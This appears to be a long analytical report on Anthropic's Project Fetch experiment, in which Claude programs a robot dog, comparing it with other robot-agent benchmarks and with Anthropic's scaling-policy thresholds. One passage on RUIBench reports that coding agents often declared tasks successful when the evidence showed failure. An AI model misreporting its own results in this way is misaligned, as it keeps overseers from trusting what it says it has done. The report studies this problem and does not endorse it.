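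Nobody appears to have repeated the rerun independently. The consulting firm Tech Jacks Solutions noted in *Physical AI's Software Gap Is Closing* (2026) that no replication existed the day after Anthropic published its results. Li and colleagues also have a language model write skills for a real Go2, and each skill goes through a code review and a simulated test before it reaches the robot, but they do not compare the model's speed with people's. Cost should not be much of an obstacle to a replication, since Understanding AI's reporter bought a Go2 Pro for $4,017, including tariffs and shipping.

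Roboticists do not seem to have published a detailed critique of Project Fetch either. The nearest thing is a general remark by Phillip Isola of MIT, who takes the idea of language models controlling robots seriously but writes in *Robot-Use Agents* that such robots still perform far worse than dedicated systems. Anthropic could also have compared Claude's programs with the software that robotics laboratories already use. A good existing localization program, for example, might track the robot more accurately than one Claude wrote in a few minutes.

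### What three trials can show

Claude completed each of the five tasks in all three trials. If it had a 63% chance of failing a task on each trial, it would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding three times in a row. For any one task, then, three successes rule out only failure rates above about 63% at the usual 95% confidence level.

Pooling the tasks gives 15 successes in 15 attempts. The equation is then (1 − *p*)¹⁵ = 0.05, which lowers the maximum failure rate to about 18%. But pooling assumes that the five tasks are equally difficult and that success at one has no effect on the others. Neither is likely to be true. One bad connection, for example, could ruin several tasks.

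We also learn nothing more from pooling about how often Claude would complete all five tasks. If Claude failed each task 18% of the time, it would complete all five in only about 37% of runs and fail at least one in the other 63%. That 63% is the same limit as before, because there were still only three complete runs. To show at the 95% level that Claude fails in fewer than 10% of runs, Anthropic would need 29 runs without a failure, or 59 to show that it fails in fewer than 5%. At about 12 minutes each, 59 runs would take 12 hours plus the time to reset the robot, so a much larger test seems practical.

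The calculation also assumes that the trials were independent. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026), an AI agent starts each attempt at a robot task in a new session and a fresh folder, with no access to earlier attempts. Ilie and colleagues do not say whether they ran Claude's trials this way. If Claude could read its old files, the second and third trials would have been much easier. It probably did not read them, because its times were mostly similar across trials rather than dropping sharply after the first.

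Other researchers have run far more trials. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) covers a study in which programs developed with a newer Claude model controlled two robot arms in eight tasks, with 30 trials of each. The success rate was 92.1%, with a margin of error of about 3 or 4 percentage points. But the study measured how often finished programs worked, while Anthropic measured how often Claude could write a working program from scratch, so the two success rates aren't directly comparable.

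The small number of trials also limits what we can conclude from the failed fetch. If Claude tried to fetch once in each trial and failed every time, its true success rate could still be as high as 63%. The stronger evidence of a real weakness is the researchers' observation that Claude's pushes were poorly controlled.

The analysis of the teams' moods in 2025 has a related problem. Anthropic gives a *p*-value of 0.0017 for the difference in negative emotion, meaning that a difference this large would rarely arise by chance. But the test it used, the Mann-Whitney U test, cannot produce a value below about 0.02 with four people on each side. So Anthropic must have used more data points than there were people, perhaps by counting sections of the recordings separately. Many sections from the same two teams can show that one team spoke more negatively that day, but not that Claude was the reason.

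### Which claims would survive a stronger baseline?

The findings that Claude can program the five tasks by itself and that it has improved since Opus 4.1 do not depend on the human times. Even if an expert could do the tasks in five minutes, Claude would still have a large advantage over beginners, which matters in practice because many people who buy a robot are beginners.

Claude's 20-times lead probably would not hold against people in general. Against an experienced Go2 developer, a lead of about two times seems more plausible, and a developer with a well-prepared laptop might win. On autonomous fetch, Claude looks worse against a stronger baseline, since Anthropic's more experienced researcher succeeded.

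## Why could Claude do alone in 2026 what it could not do in 2025?

The most likely reason is that newer Claude models are better at programming in general, including working out why a program fails. Better software around the model and newer information about the robot may also have helped. Ilie and colleagues did not test these causes separately, so most of the evidence comes from other experiments.

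### General scaling, and the step from helping to working alone

Ilie and colleagues credit general scaling and say that Anthropic made no concerted effort on robotics. This is plausible, because the five tasks that Claude finished are mostly ordinary programming. But "general scaling" could mean a larger model, more data or more practice at working as an agent, and the term clearly rules out only a special effort on robotics.

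Anthropic's researchers also see the same sequence here as in cybersecurity, where models first helped people, then people helped models, and finally models did most of the work alone. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that a Claude model had, for the first time, broken into a simulated computer network without help. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved all five network challenges in Anthropic's set.

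The sequence describes the order of events but does not explain it. If a person can supply whatever a model lacks, the two together will be able to do a task before the model can do it alone. That order would hold whether the model improved through scaling, a better harness or newer documentation. The sequence also doesn't predict how long each step takes.

Project Fetch has no clear middle step. The closest is the researcher's role in the rerun, which was to plug in the cable and approve Claude's commands. Anthropic tried Opus 4.1 alone in 2025, and it got stuck connecting to the robot. Anthropic has not reported similar trials of Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, so we don't know when Claude first became able to do the five tasks by itself.

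### A better model or a better harness?

Claude Code was six months old at the time of the 2025 experiment, and Anthropic has kept developing it. A model can do much better with improved tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 describes a test in which the model had to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy calculations on a chip. Opus 4.6 made the kernel 190 times faster with the standard tools and 427 times faster with an experimental set.

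Anthropic's staff also value the harness. Anthropic surveyed 18 employees, mainly heavy users of Claude Code, about Claude Opus 4.5. Most would rather have lost the model than Claude Code, and Anthropic concluded that the harness contributed most to their productivity gains. This goes a bit too far, since someone who lost Opus 4.5 could presumably still have used an older Claude model in Claude Code. The survey therefore compares the value of a good harness with that of a somewhat better model, and is little evidence of how useful the harness would be with a weak model.

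The harness can't be the whole explanation. Berman and colleagues gave all their models the same robot tasks, prompts and scoring code, and switched off the built-in tools of Anthropic's software. Newer Claude models still did better. When the models steered a simulated Go2 through a set of navigation tasks, one of the two clear jumps came between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. The robot was already connected in these tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about Project Fetch, but they do show that the models themselves improved.

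Some of this improvement came from getting better at learning from mistakes. On simple control problems, such as balancing a pendulum, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did very slightly better than later models on the first try, but the later models did better on subsequent attempts. Learning from mistakes should help with an unfamiliar robot, where the first attempt to connect often fails and the error message has several possible causes.

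But much of Opus 4.7's code in the rerun worked the first time, which skill at retrying cannot explain. Either the model checked the robot and laptop more carefully before writing any code, or it already knew more about the Go2's software.

### Did maximum effort make the difference?

Opus 4.7 ran at maximum effort with adaptive thinking, which Anthropic introduced with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. More thinking could help a model choose among several ways to connect to the robot.

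Berman and colleagues found little benefit from more reasoning effort in their own tests. On navigation tasks scored from 0 to 100, Opus 4.7's results with no reasoning, a fixed reasoning budget and maximum adaptive thinking were within 4 points of one another. On simple control problems, newer models did worse with a larger budget, possibly because they made their programs too complicated. Effort is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of Claude's improvement. It could still matter more for choosing a software library than for steering a robot, and Ilie and colleagues report no trials at a lower effort setting.

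### Had Claude read about the robot, or about the experiment?

Opus 4.7 had much newer training data than the 2025 models. Anthropic trained Opus 4 on public internet data up to March 2025, and Opus 4.1 was an incremental update to it. The *Claude Opus 4.7* page in Anthropic's developer documentation lists a training cutoff of January 2026. In those ten months, Go2 owners could have published more example programs, corrected some of the false claims that misled Team Claude-less, or described the errors they ran into.

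Anthropic published its report on the human teams on 12 November 2025, at least seven weeks before Opus 4.7's training cutoff. So the training data may have included the report, though Anthropic does not say.

Even if it had, the report would not have helped much. Ilie and colleagues wrote that one team had wrongly discarded the easiest of several ways to connect to the robot, but they did not say which it was. They also left out code, network addresses, software versions, and the robot's make and model. The most useful hints were warnings about flipped coordinates and a green ball on green grass. The first could have saved a few minutes on localization, but neither would have helped with the connection, where Opus 4.1 had got stuck.

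The human teams' own code would have been far more useful. Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 partly on data it had generated internally, and programs or conversations from the 2025 experiment could have ended up in the training data for Opus 4.7. There is no sign that they did, but Anthropic could easily check.

Opus 4.7 may also have been able to search the web during the trials. Claude Code can do this, but Ilie and colleagues do not say whether they allowed it. If they did, the training cutoff matters less, because the model could have read current instructions for the Go2 while it worked.

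### An experiment that would separate the causes

Anthropic could repeat the five tasks while changing one thing at a time. Every trial would use the same laptop and prompt, with web search switched off.

| Possible cause | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Better harness | Opus 4.1 in the 2025 and 2026 versions of Claude Code | It succeeds only in the newer version |
| Maximum effort | Opus 4.7 at low and maximum effort | It fails, or takes much longer, at low effort |
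| Newer Go2 documentation | Opus 4.1 with and without a folder of current documentation | It succeeds only with the folder |
| The 2025 report | Opus 4.6 with and without the text of the report | It does much better with the text |
| General programming skill | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.7 on a robot released after January 2026 | Opus 4.7 is still far ahead |

Opus 4.6 is a good model for testing the effect of the report because its training data cannot include the report. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 as the model's training data cutoff, while the Opus 4.6 system card gives May 2025 for public internet data. Opus 4.6 may also be close to Opus 4.7 in ability. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi reads Anthropic as treating the two models as functionally the same on autonomy, though he thinks Opus 4.7 is clearly somewhat better.

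The last comparison is the most informative because neither model could have learned about a robot that did not exist when its training data ended. If Opus 4.7 lost most of its lead with that robot, knowledge of the Go2 would explain its lead better than general skill would.

The table has nine combinations of model and conditions. With ten trials of each and a limit of one hour per trial, the experiment would need at most 90 hours with a robot. It would not show whether Claude improved because the model was larger or because it was better trained as an agent. To test that, Anthropic could compare saved versions of one model from different points in its training.

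### The simulated quadruped

Before Project Fetch, Anthropic measured robot-related skill with the simulated robot-dog task in the Claude 4 system card. In this task, the model sets up reinforcement learning, runs the training within a limited budget, looks at the result and adjusts the method, rather than steering the robot.

The reward function and the hyperparameters matter a lot in this setup. The reward function is the formula that scores the robot's movements during training, for example by adding points for speed and subtracting them for falling. Hyperparameters are settings of the training method, such as how much the control policy changes after each batch of experience. Anthropic reports results for easier variants called "no hyperparameter" and "no reward function". The names suggest that the model has to supply the missing part itself.

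At first, Anthropic scaled the scores so that the pass mark was 1. Starting with Opus 4.5, it published unscaled scores with a pass mark of 12, which it considers equivalent to four hours of expert work. The last column of the table shows those later scores divided by 12.

| Model | Score published | Best score | Best score if the pass mark is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | May 2025 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
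| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 1.183 | 1.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 19.48 | 1.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 20.96 | 1.75 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 30.87 | 2.57 |

If Anthropic kept the same pass mark, Opus 4.5's best score was about 37% higher than Opus 4.1's, not 16 times higher as the published numbers suggest. Reliability improved more. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Opus 4.1 passed in only 1 of 30 trials, whereas Opus 4.5's median score was above the pass mark, so it passed at least half the time.

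In its November report, Anthropic said it chose robotics partly because Claude could not yet do the simulated task autonomously, citing the Claude 4 results. That reason was soon out of date, because Opus 4.5 came out later that month and usually passed.

The improvement between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 matches the jump in Berman and colleagues' navigation tests. Opus 4.5's training data ended in August 2025, so the report on the human teams cannot have caused either improvement. Opus 4.5 might already have been able to do some or all of the five Project Fetch tasks in November 2025, but Anthropic has not published a test of this. The simulated task is only loosely related to those five, since none of them involves training a control policy, and the simulated task involves no cables, sensors or incompatible software.

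Mythos Preview's score appears to be the latest Anthropic has published. By then, recent models all passed the task, so it was no longer useful as a warning. Anthropic included the result only for comparison with earlier models.

### Why Anthropic connects robots with automated AI research

The simulated quadruped task is one of a set of tests of AI research skills. A model that can design and tune reinforcement learning for a robot can use similar skills to help develop other AI systems.

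Anthropic runs these tests because of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which ties the safeguards for its models to what the models can do. In 2025, one of the policy's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. A higher one was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress. The worry is that AI systems could speed up AI development so much that Anthropic's methods for assessing risk would no longer keep up.

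In the 2025 report, Ilie and colleagues wrote that Claude had not reached this threshold. But they argued that if models approached it, Anthropic would need to monitor their skill with robots and other hardware, which was not itself a threshold but might improve abruptly. For example, a model that could do AI research by itself might find better ways to train robot controllers, and do so faster than people could test the results.

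Anthropic later tied the risk more directly to robotics. The system card for Mythos Preview describes the danger as AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. Version 3.1 of the policy, which took effect in April 2026, sets the threshold for AI research much higher than the work of one junior employee. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling the pace.

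In practice, Anthropic still looks mainly at AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines that section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, where Anthropic argued that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low for any kind of automated research. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for the other fields because it understood AI research best.

Because its models were passing most of the automated tests, Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 employees. Five at first thought Opus 4.6 could already replace an entry-level researcher, or probably could within three months with better tools. Anthropic followed up and reported that none of the 16 believed this. METR noted that one of them had never directly said they didn't believe it.

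Anthropic's later assessments have been similar but less confident. In April, it judged that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, mainly because of its staff's daily experience with the model. In June, it placed Mythos 5 well below its human engineers. In its August risk report, Anthropic rates the danger from automated research as "low", but is noticeably less sure of this than before, according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) explains that the report also covers an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5.

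So far, Anthropic's threshold for automated research has not worked as an early warning for robot programming. Between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.7, Claude went from getting stuck connecting to the robot to finishing all five programming tasks, while Anthropic continued to judge that its models had not crossed the threshold. To know how well its models handle hardware, Anthropic will have to keep testing them on it.

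## Do other tests of AI models on robots agree?

Results from other tests mostly support Project Fetch's findings that recent AI models can program a robot when known algorithms are enough, and that precise contact with objects is harder. But they show that coding agents can learn delicate tasks if they get to practise, and that models often misjudge whether they have finished. Project Fetch was unlikely to reveal this last weakness because a researcher approved each move to the next task.

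Few of these tests include connecting to an unfamiliar machine, the step that stopped Opus 4.1 in 2025. The researchers usually supply a robot or simulator that already accepts commands from a program. Readers can therefore learn little from the results about the part of Project Fetch where AI help made the biggest difference to the human teams.

### Following a person with a drone

The test most similar to Project Fetch is Project Pilot, which Anthropic and Andon Labs published in July 2026. The goal was for a small drone to find a particular person in an office and follow them. The drone was a consumer model that cost about $100, according to OODA Loop's *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person*. Andon Labs divided the job into five sub-tasks, which make up a benchmark called Drone-Bench.

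| Sub-task | What the model's code has to do | Closest part of Project Fetch |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct | Turn videos of the office into a 3D model and a flat map of obstacles | None |
| Localize | Place the drone on the map by comparing its view with frames from known positions | Localization |
| Navigate | Plan a route between rooms and fly it, correcting the drone's position on the way | None |
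| Detect | Find the person in the video, using a reference photo of their face | Ball detection |
| Follow | Keep the person in the middle of the picture and at a steady distance | Approaching the ball |

Andon Labs built a software version of each sub-task so that it could test a model many times without flying the drone. To set a standard for the models, its staff, who are AI experts but not full-time roboticists, worked with coding agents to write an algorithm for each sub-task. They then combined the algorithms and flew the real drone through the whole job. A model passes a sub-task if its code does at least as well as the staff's algorithm.

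This baseline is closer to Team Claude than to Team Claude-less, since the people had AI help. Anthropic and Andon Labs chose it because people now rarely write software without AI. But it comes from one group of non-specialists, and a drone engineer might have done better.

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the oldest was GPT-4o. Newer models generally got further on every sub-task. Claude Fable 5 did best. In its best runs, it passed every sub-task except reconstruction, where the best score was about 47% of the baseline. On average over its runs, it passed only three of the five sub-tasks.

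The best of ten runs is a lenient measure. A model that reached the baseline in only 20% of its runs would have an 89% chance of reaching it at least once in ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Anthropic and Andon Labs estimate that models' consistent performance lags their best performance by about six months. The gap was smaller in Project Fetch, where Opus 4.7 finished all five timed tasks in all three trials, but those tasks were easier and the researchers judged them less strictly.

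Anthropic and Andon Labs also let Fable 5's code fly the real drone. The code detected and followed the person noticeably better than the baseline algorithms. However, it could not get the drone from room to room, and it once flew the drone toward a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. The errors started in the reconstruction and grew worse in localization and navigation, much as errors can build up in a fetch program.

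Some of Fable 5's methods were sophisticated. In one attempt, it estimated the tilt of the drone's camera to within four degrees by finding the grout lines between floor tiles in a video and working out where they would meet in the distance. In another, it built a rough simulation of the drone's following task and used it to catch bugs before submitting its code. In both cases the model was checking its work, which may also be how Opus 4.7 got so much of its robot code right the first time.

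Reconstruction soon stopped being an obstacle. On 21 September 2026, *Le dernier modèle d'OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus* (Bloj, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had become the first model to pass Drone-Bench, beating the AI-assisted human baseline on all five tasks. Anthropic and Andon Labs had predicted in July that the complete job would suddenly become feasible once a model could do the reconstruction.

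Passing five separate tests is easier than completing a flight in which all five steps have to work together. But GPT-6 Astra's result is strong evidence that the reconstruction problem was temporary. It also suggests that the failed fetch of June 2026 may not be a lasting limit.

### What Drone-Bench does better than Project Fetch

Drone-Bench's biggest improvement over Project Fetch is measuring partial progress. Project Fetch recorded autonomous fetch as a single failure. If Anthropic had scored finding the ball, getting behind it and pushing it separately, it could have shown how close each model came and which step was improving.

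Simulation also makes it practical to run many trials and compare many models. Andon Labs ran the tests itself, so Anthropic had no access to Drone-Bench. This is a useful safeguard, although the two worked together on the project and published it jointly.

In other respects Project Fetch is the better test. It took place entirely on a real robot, with real cables and sensor data. It also measured how long Claude took. Drone-Bench scores how well the finished code works, so it cannot test the claim that Claude is 20 times faster than people.

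Drone-Bench is also narrow. The drone flew slowly in one office with only a few people around. A model might do well there and badly in a building with long, identical corridors. In Andon Labs' broader test of a related skill, agents draw floor plans of 50 apartments from about 20 photographs of each, according to Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2*.

Holder's *DroneBench*, a separate test with a similar name, covers the lower-level work of making a drone fly. It gave models four tasks in building a drone's control system. One was system identification, which means working out from data how a machine responds to commands. Recent models succeeded more than half the time. This is some evidence that models can also handle a part of robot programming that Project Fetch left to the Go2's built-in walking controller.

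### How much do ready-made functions help?

In Project Fetch, Claude could tell the robot to walk forward without working out how to move its legs. *CaP-X* measured how much this kind of help matters for robot arms. It tested 12 models on seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes or passing an object from one arm to another, with 100 trials of each task under each set of conditions.

In the easiest conditions, the models could call functions that people had designed for such tasks. In the hardest, they had only basic functions, such as one that calculates the joint angles that put the robot's hand in a certain place. The average success rate fell steadily as the functions became more basic. With one attempt and only the basic functions, no model matched the programs that the seven researchers wrote.

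That comparison put the models at a disadvantage, because the researchers had been able to test and debug their programs. The models did much better when they could run their code, read the error messages and try again. Gemini 3 Pro, the most capable model in the test, succeeded more often with basic functions and several attempts than with the designed functions and one attempt.

*CaP-X* then introduced an agent that made repeated attempts, drew on a library of nine functions collected from the models' earlier successes, and merged several candidate programs into one at each step. With only the basic functions to build on, the agent matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks. The models dated from 2025, so newer ones would probably do better.

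Showing the models new camera images after each attempt made them do worse than giving them only the program's text output. They did best when a second model looked at the images and described in words what had changed. *CaP-X* suggests that models may have little training in combining code with pictures of a physical task. If Opus 4.7 had the same weakness, it could easily read an error message from the robot's software but have trouble seeing why a ball had rolled left.

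In another test, a simulated robot on wheels had to find and pick up a radio. The human-written program succeeded in 36% of 25 trials and the agent in 56%. The human-written program often failed because the robot drove too close and lost sight of the radio, while the agent moved the robot to get a better view. A robot dog has a similar problem when a beach ball no longer fits in its camera's view, and an agent that noticed this could write a program that makes the dog back up and look again.

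### Should the program or the model make the decisions?

A robot program can run from start to finish or return control to the model after each movement. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* compared these options on five simulated tasks for two-armed robots, including pouring, folding clothes and swapping blocks. One AI agent wrote tools for complete movements, such as picking up an object and putting it down elsewhere. A second agent then used them to do the tasks.

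In the second role, four models had an average success rate of 18% when they had to specify each position of the robot's fingertips, and 53% when they could use the tools. Two of the models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, also tried writing a complete program in advance with the same tools. They succeeded in 24% of attempts this way, compared with 56% when they looked at the result of each movement before choosing the next.

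Half of that gap came from one task, swapping blocks, where the success rate rose by 80 percentage points. Choosing after each movement raised the rate by 20 points on each of the other four tasks, which is a difference of only two attempts because each task had ten attempts per condition. But the rate rose on all five tasks, which makes the result more convincing than any one task would alone.

A person using the same tools through a graphical interface succeeded in 23 of 25 attempts. The tools were therefore good enough for most of the tasks, and the models failed many attempts because they used them badly.

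*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) made a larger comparison. It tested two coding agents, Claude Code running Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra, on 30 simulated tasks with 13 ways to control a robot arm. The tasks ranged from the Tower of Hanoi to inserting a graphics card. Changing only the control method raised Claude Code's success rate from 45% to 81%.

When Claude Code had to issue one action at a time, its success rate averaged 64% across six types of action and was 75% at best, so its 81% came from a method that let it write programs. Codex averaged 70% with one action at a time, and its success rate varied less by type of action, from 64% to 75%.

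The poor results of programs written in advance don't necessarily contradict this, because the programs in *RUIBench* could check the camera and change course while running, and the model got control back after each one. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, the complete program ran without the model, so nobody could step in if something unexpected happened. Together, the studies suggest that a model should write programs for stretches of work it can predict, and look at the result before going on.

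Bai and colleagues also ran 650 trials with a real robot arm, where the models benefited more from frequent chances to correct small errors than they had in simulation. This fits the human teams' success with gentle nudges in Project Fetch. It also suggests that a fetch program tested in a simulator may need more frequent checks on a warehouse floor.

### Can agents learn precise tasks?

Claude could not push a ball accurately in Project Fetch, but coding agents have since done more delicate tasks with robot arms. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), agents trained and improved control policies on real two-armed robots until the policies reached a 99% success rate. The tasks included pushing a T-shaped block into position, putting pins into 4-millimetre holes and cutting a zip tie.

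People first helped the agents build a program that put the objects back after each attempt and another that recognized success. They recorded a few minutes of successful and failed attempts as examples for the second program, and set limits on how the robot could move. The agents then ran the experiments by themselves, choosing training methods, reading the logs and changing the code.

The 99% allows for up to eight retries within one trial, so it does not mean that the robot got the task right first time in 99 cases out of 100. If every attempt were independent, a robot with only a 40% chance of success on each attempt would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in nine attempts (1 − 0.6⁹). Xiao and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that recovering from a mistake is part of being reliable. That is reasonable for a pin that misses its hole, and it would be reasonable for a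 robot dog that can go and get a stray ball.

In one of their comparisons, three agents tried to write rules for pushing the T-shaped block without training a neural network. One was Claude Code with Opus 4.7, the model from the 2026 rerun. All three succeeded in simulation, where Claude Code and Codex each reached 95% in about two hours, but two failed on the real robot. Xiao and colleagues blame friction and other conditions that vary between attempts. This test is the closest parallel to Claude's failed fetch because both involve pushing an object without gripping it.

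More robots made the work faster. With eight robots and eight agents sharing what they learned, the time to solve the pushing task fell from about five hours to two, and the time for the pins fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. The agents' total token use grew faster than the number of robots.

Practice would be harder to automate for Project Fetch. A robot arm can put a pin back where it started, but a robot dog that could reliably return a ball to its starting point would already have learned most of the task. Anthropic could avoid some of this difficulty by starting each practice run wherever the ball stopped, or by having a person put it back.

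Simulation can also replace much of the practice on a real robot. *SimEX* describes agents that build a rough simulation of the workspace from a photograph. In the simulation, they invent tasks, find out what they are bad at and improve their tools. They then try the real robot, and after each attempt they correct the simulation and use it to compare possible fixes.

With about 10 minutes on the real robot per task, the agents succeeded in 26 of 30 final trials at folding towels, scanning barcodes and handling plates, compared with 3 of 30 for the best alternative method. The simulation did not have to be accurate, and its towels only crudely imitated real cloth. This is encouraging for fetching a beach ball, which is also soft and hard to simulate.

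Agents can also carry lessons from one task to another. *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a detailed record of everything a robot program did, with images from before and after each step. When an agent fixed a failure and a second agent confirmed the fix, the lesson went into a library for later tasks.

In one case, a simulated robot could see a radio on a table but repeatedly failed to drive up to it. According to the record, the program was choosing stopping points within about 20 centimetres of the table's edge, which the route planner rejected to avoid a collision. The agent rewrote the program to try approaching from other directions, and the robot picked up the radio. Without the record, a programmer might have wasted time improving the robot's vision, which was already working.

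With Claude Opus 5.5, the system averaged 99% across 80 simulated tabletop tasks in the LIBERO-Pro benchmark. The agents practised each task on a few arrangements of the objects, and Lu and colleagues scored the final programs on arrangements the agents had not seen. Longer tasks that the agents had not practised were much harder. In the main experiments, which used the older Opus 4.6, the success rate on these tasks was 31%, compared with 4% for an earlier system. GPT-6 Astra also used the system to solve a Rubik's Cube with a real pair of robot arms.

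Much of this came from the software around the model. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such agents, notes that in tests that removed parts of the system, the detailed record and the library together raised average success on LIBERO-Pro from 14% to 62%. Searching through a variety of programs added another 10 percentage points. These results support Ilie and colleagues' view that Claude could probably program the fetch with more time and scaffolding.

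### What happens without practice or extra time?

*Embodied First Exam*, published in November 2026, reports less favorable results. It contains 1,156 simulated tasks on 47 robots, including arms, humanoids and drones. It tested eight coding agents on 456 of the harder tasks, giving each agent one attempt per task. The agents could steer the robot directly, write a program or train a policy.

In the standard setting, an agent gets only what the robot's sensors would provide, and it usually cannot restart after a mistake. The simulation pauses while the model thinks. In the privileged setting, the agent can read the exact position of everything in the simulator and restart any number of times. The researchers also ran 54 timing-sensitive tasks both with and without the pause.

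| Model | Standard setting, 456 tasks | Privileged setting, 391 tasks | Timing tasks with pauses | The same tasks in real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 34% | 77% | 23 of 54 | 17 of 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25% | 59% | 10 of 54 | 4 of 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 24% | 43% | 15 of 54 | 5 of 54 |

The standard scores would be higher on a fairer sample of tasks, because the researchers removed tasks that they considered easy or that a smaller model had already solved. Comparing the two settings is more informative. On the 391 tasks that appear in both, GPT-6 Astra solved 77% with full access, so most were within its abilities, but it solved only 30% with sensors alone and a single attempt.

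Being able to start again helped GPT-6 Astra more than knowing exactly where everything was. At stages that needed precision, fresh attempts helped but exact positions alone did not. This matches what the practice systems achieved with robot arms. It also suggests that Claude might not have fetched the ball with a better camera alone, and that repeated attempts would have been more useful.

The programming tasks in Project Fetch were much more forgiving than the standard setting. If a connection failed, Claude could read the error and try again, with nothing in the room changed. But a badly pushed ball changes the situation for the next attempt. This may be much of the reason Claude quickly succeeded at five tasks but failed the sixth.

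The exam also included soccer, its closest task to chasing a beach ball. Soccer is harder than fetch because there is an opponent. When the researchers gave the agents a graphics processor and training software, the agents trained policies for soccer, and only those policies won. This result agrees with the robotics research on dribbling.

All three of the strongest models did worse in real time. In *RUIBench*, Bai and colleagues added a fixed 8 seconds for each of the model's replies, and Claude Code typically needed 19 replies per task when it could use skills such as picking and placing. That is about two and a half minutes of waiting, while a scripted program finished the average task in 38 seconds.

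### Do models know when they have finished?

A robot that fetches a ball also has to recognize that the ball is back on the patch. Small models are poor at judging when a task like this is finished, even when they steer well. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* presents DroneCATS, a simulated test in which nine models steered drones directly rather than through code. The models looked at the camera image, picked a point to fly to or turned to search, and declared when they had arrived.

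In episodes that involved approaching a visible target, the small model Qwen3.5-9B got close enough 90% of the time but succeeded only 35% of the time, because it declared its arrival too early or not at all. Some small models reached the target area more reliably than larger ones but still failed more episodes. Small models also had trouble commanding four drones at once, and copied the same coordinates into four different camera views.

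Larger models have a similar problem. In *RUIBench*, a program scored each task as a success or failure from the robot's movements, and the model was not shown the result. Bai and colleagues found that the agents often declared success when the available evidence showed they had failed. Checking each movement separately did not solve this, since a robot can carry out every step as instructed and still leave the task unfinished.

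Adding a second model as a judge is of limited help. Li and colleagues' survey cites a test of 13 systems that decide from images whether a robot arm has succeeded. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, which is the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. Guessing would score 0.5.

Suppose a judge is right about 77% of successes and 77% of failures, and a robot succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts. The judge will report failure for about 21 of the successes and about 8 of the 10 failures, so nearly three quarters of its failure reports will be false alarms. An agent that relied on this judge would spend much of its time repairing programs that already worked.

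The five timed tasks in Project Fetch mostly avoided the problem, because Claude could tell from the data whether the camera or the lidar was working, and a researcher judged the results. To fetch without supervision, the program would need its own reliable check, which Team Claude's green-ball detector could not provide at first.

### Why did AI help robot beginners but not professionals?

The professional programmers in Fares and Herbold's trial finished fewer jobs with an AI agent than without one, which seems to contradict the 2025 experiment. This is probably largely because they used a weak model. Their employer could not send customers' code to an outside company, so the agent had to run on a single local server. Other firms with confidential designs may face the same restriction, and the newest Claude model's results are less relevant to those that do.

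The type of work differed too. The programmers wrote in RAPID, the manufacturer ABB's language for its own robots, and a model's training data probably includes far less RAPID than Python. They normally check a program by watching the robot move in a simulator, and they missed this visual feedback when working through the agent. In Project Fetch, Claude could test much of its code by checking text output and data.

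The agent did help with one kind of job, writing movements between every pair of positions in a set. Each pair needs a routine in each direction, so *n* positions need *n* × (*n* − 1) routines. Ten positions need 90 routines, all very similar. A person can easily make a mistake writing them, while a model can produce them quickly from a clear pattern.

The results with the agent also improved between the two test days, which were eight weeks apart. The programmers had time to practise, and Fares and Herbold changed the setup so that the agent automatically had the RAPID manual and the task description. On the first day, the programmers were supposed to call up the agent's three special skills themselves, but they mostly didn't.

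Experience with AI mattered more for success with the agent than experience with robots. This finding is tentative because the study included only four programmers, but it fits well with the 2025 experiment, in which the members of Team Claude knew little about robots but used Claude every day at work. Robot beginners who were also new to AI might have gained much less from Claude.

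## What changes if AI models can set up and run robots?

The most immediate change is that people need much less time and specialist knowledge to connect an unfamiliar robot to a computer and write its first working software. In Project Fetch, this work held up Team Claude-less for a whole morning, while Opus 4.7 did it in minutes. Ilie and colleagues expect that people will now reach the point of using a robot sooner.

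The saving matters most to people who have many different machines and little time to program them. A factory can set up a robot arm once and run it for years, but a laboratory may rearrange its instruments for every new experiment. Much of the early use has been in laboratories.

### The Model Hardware Standard

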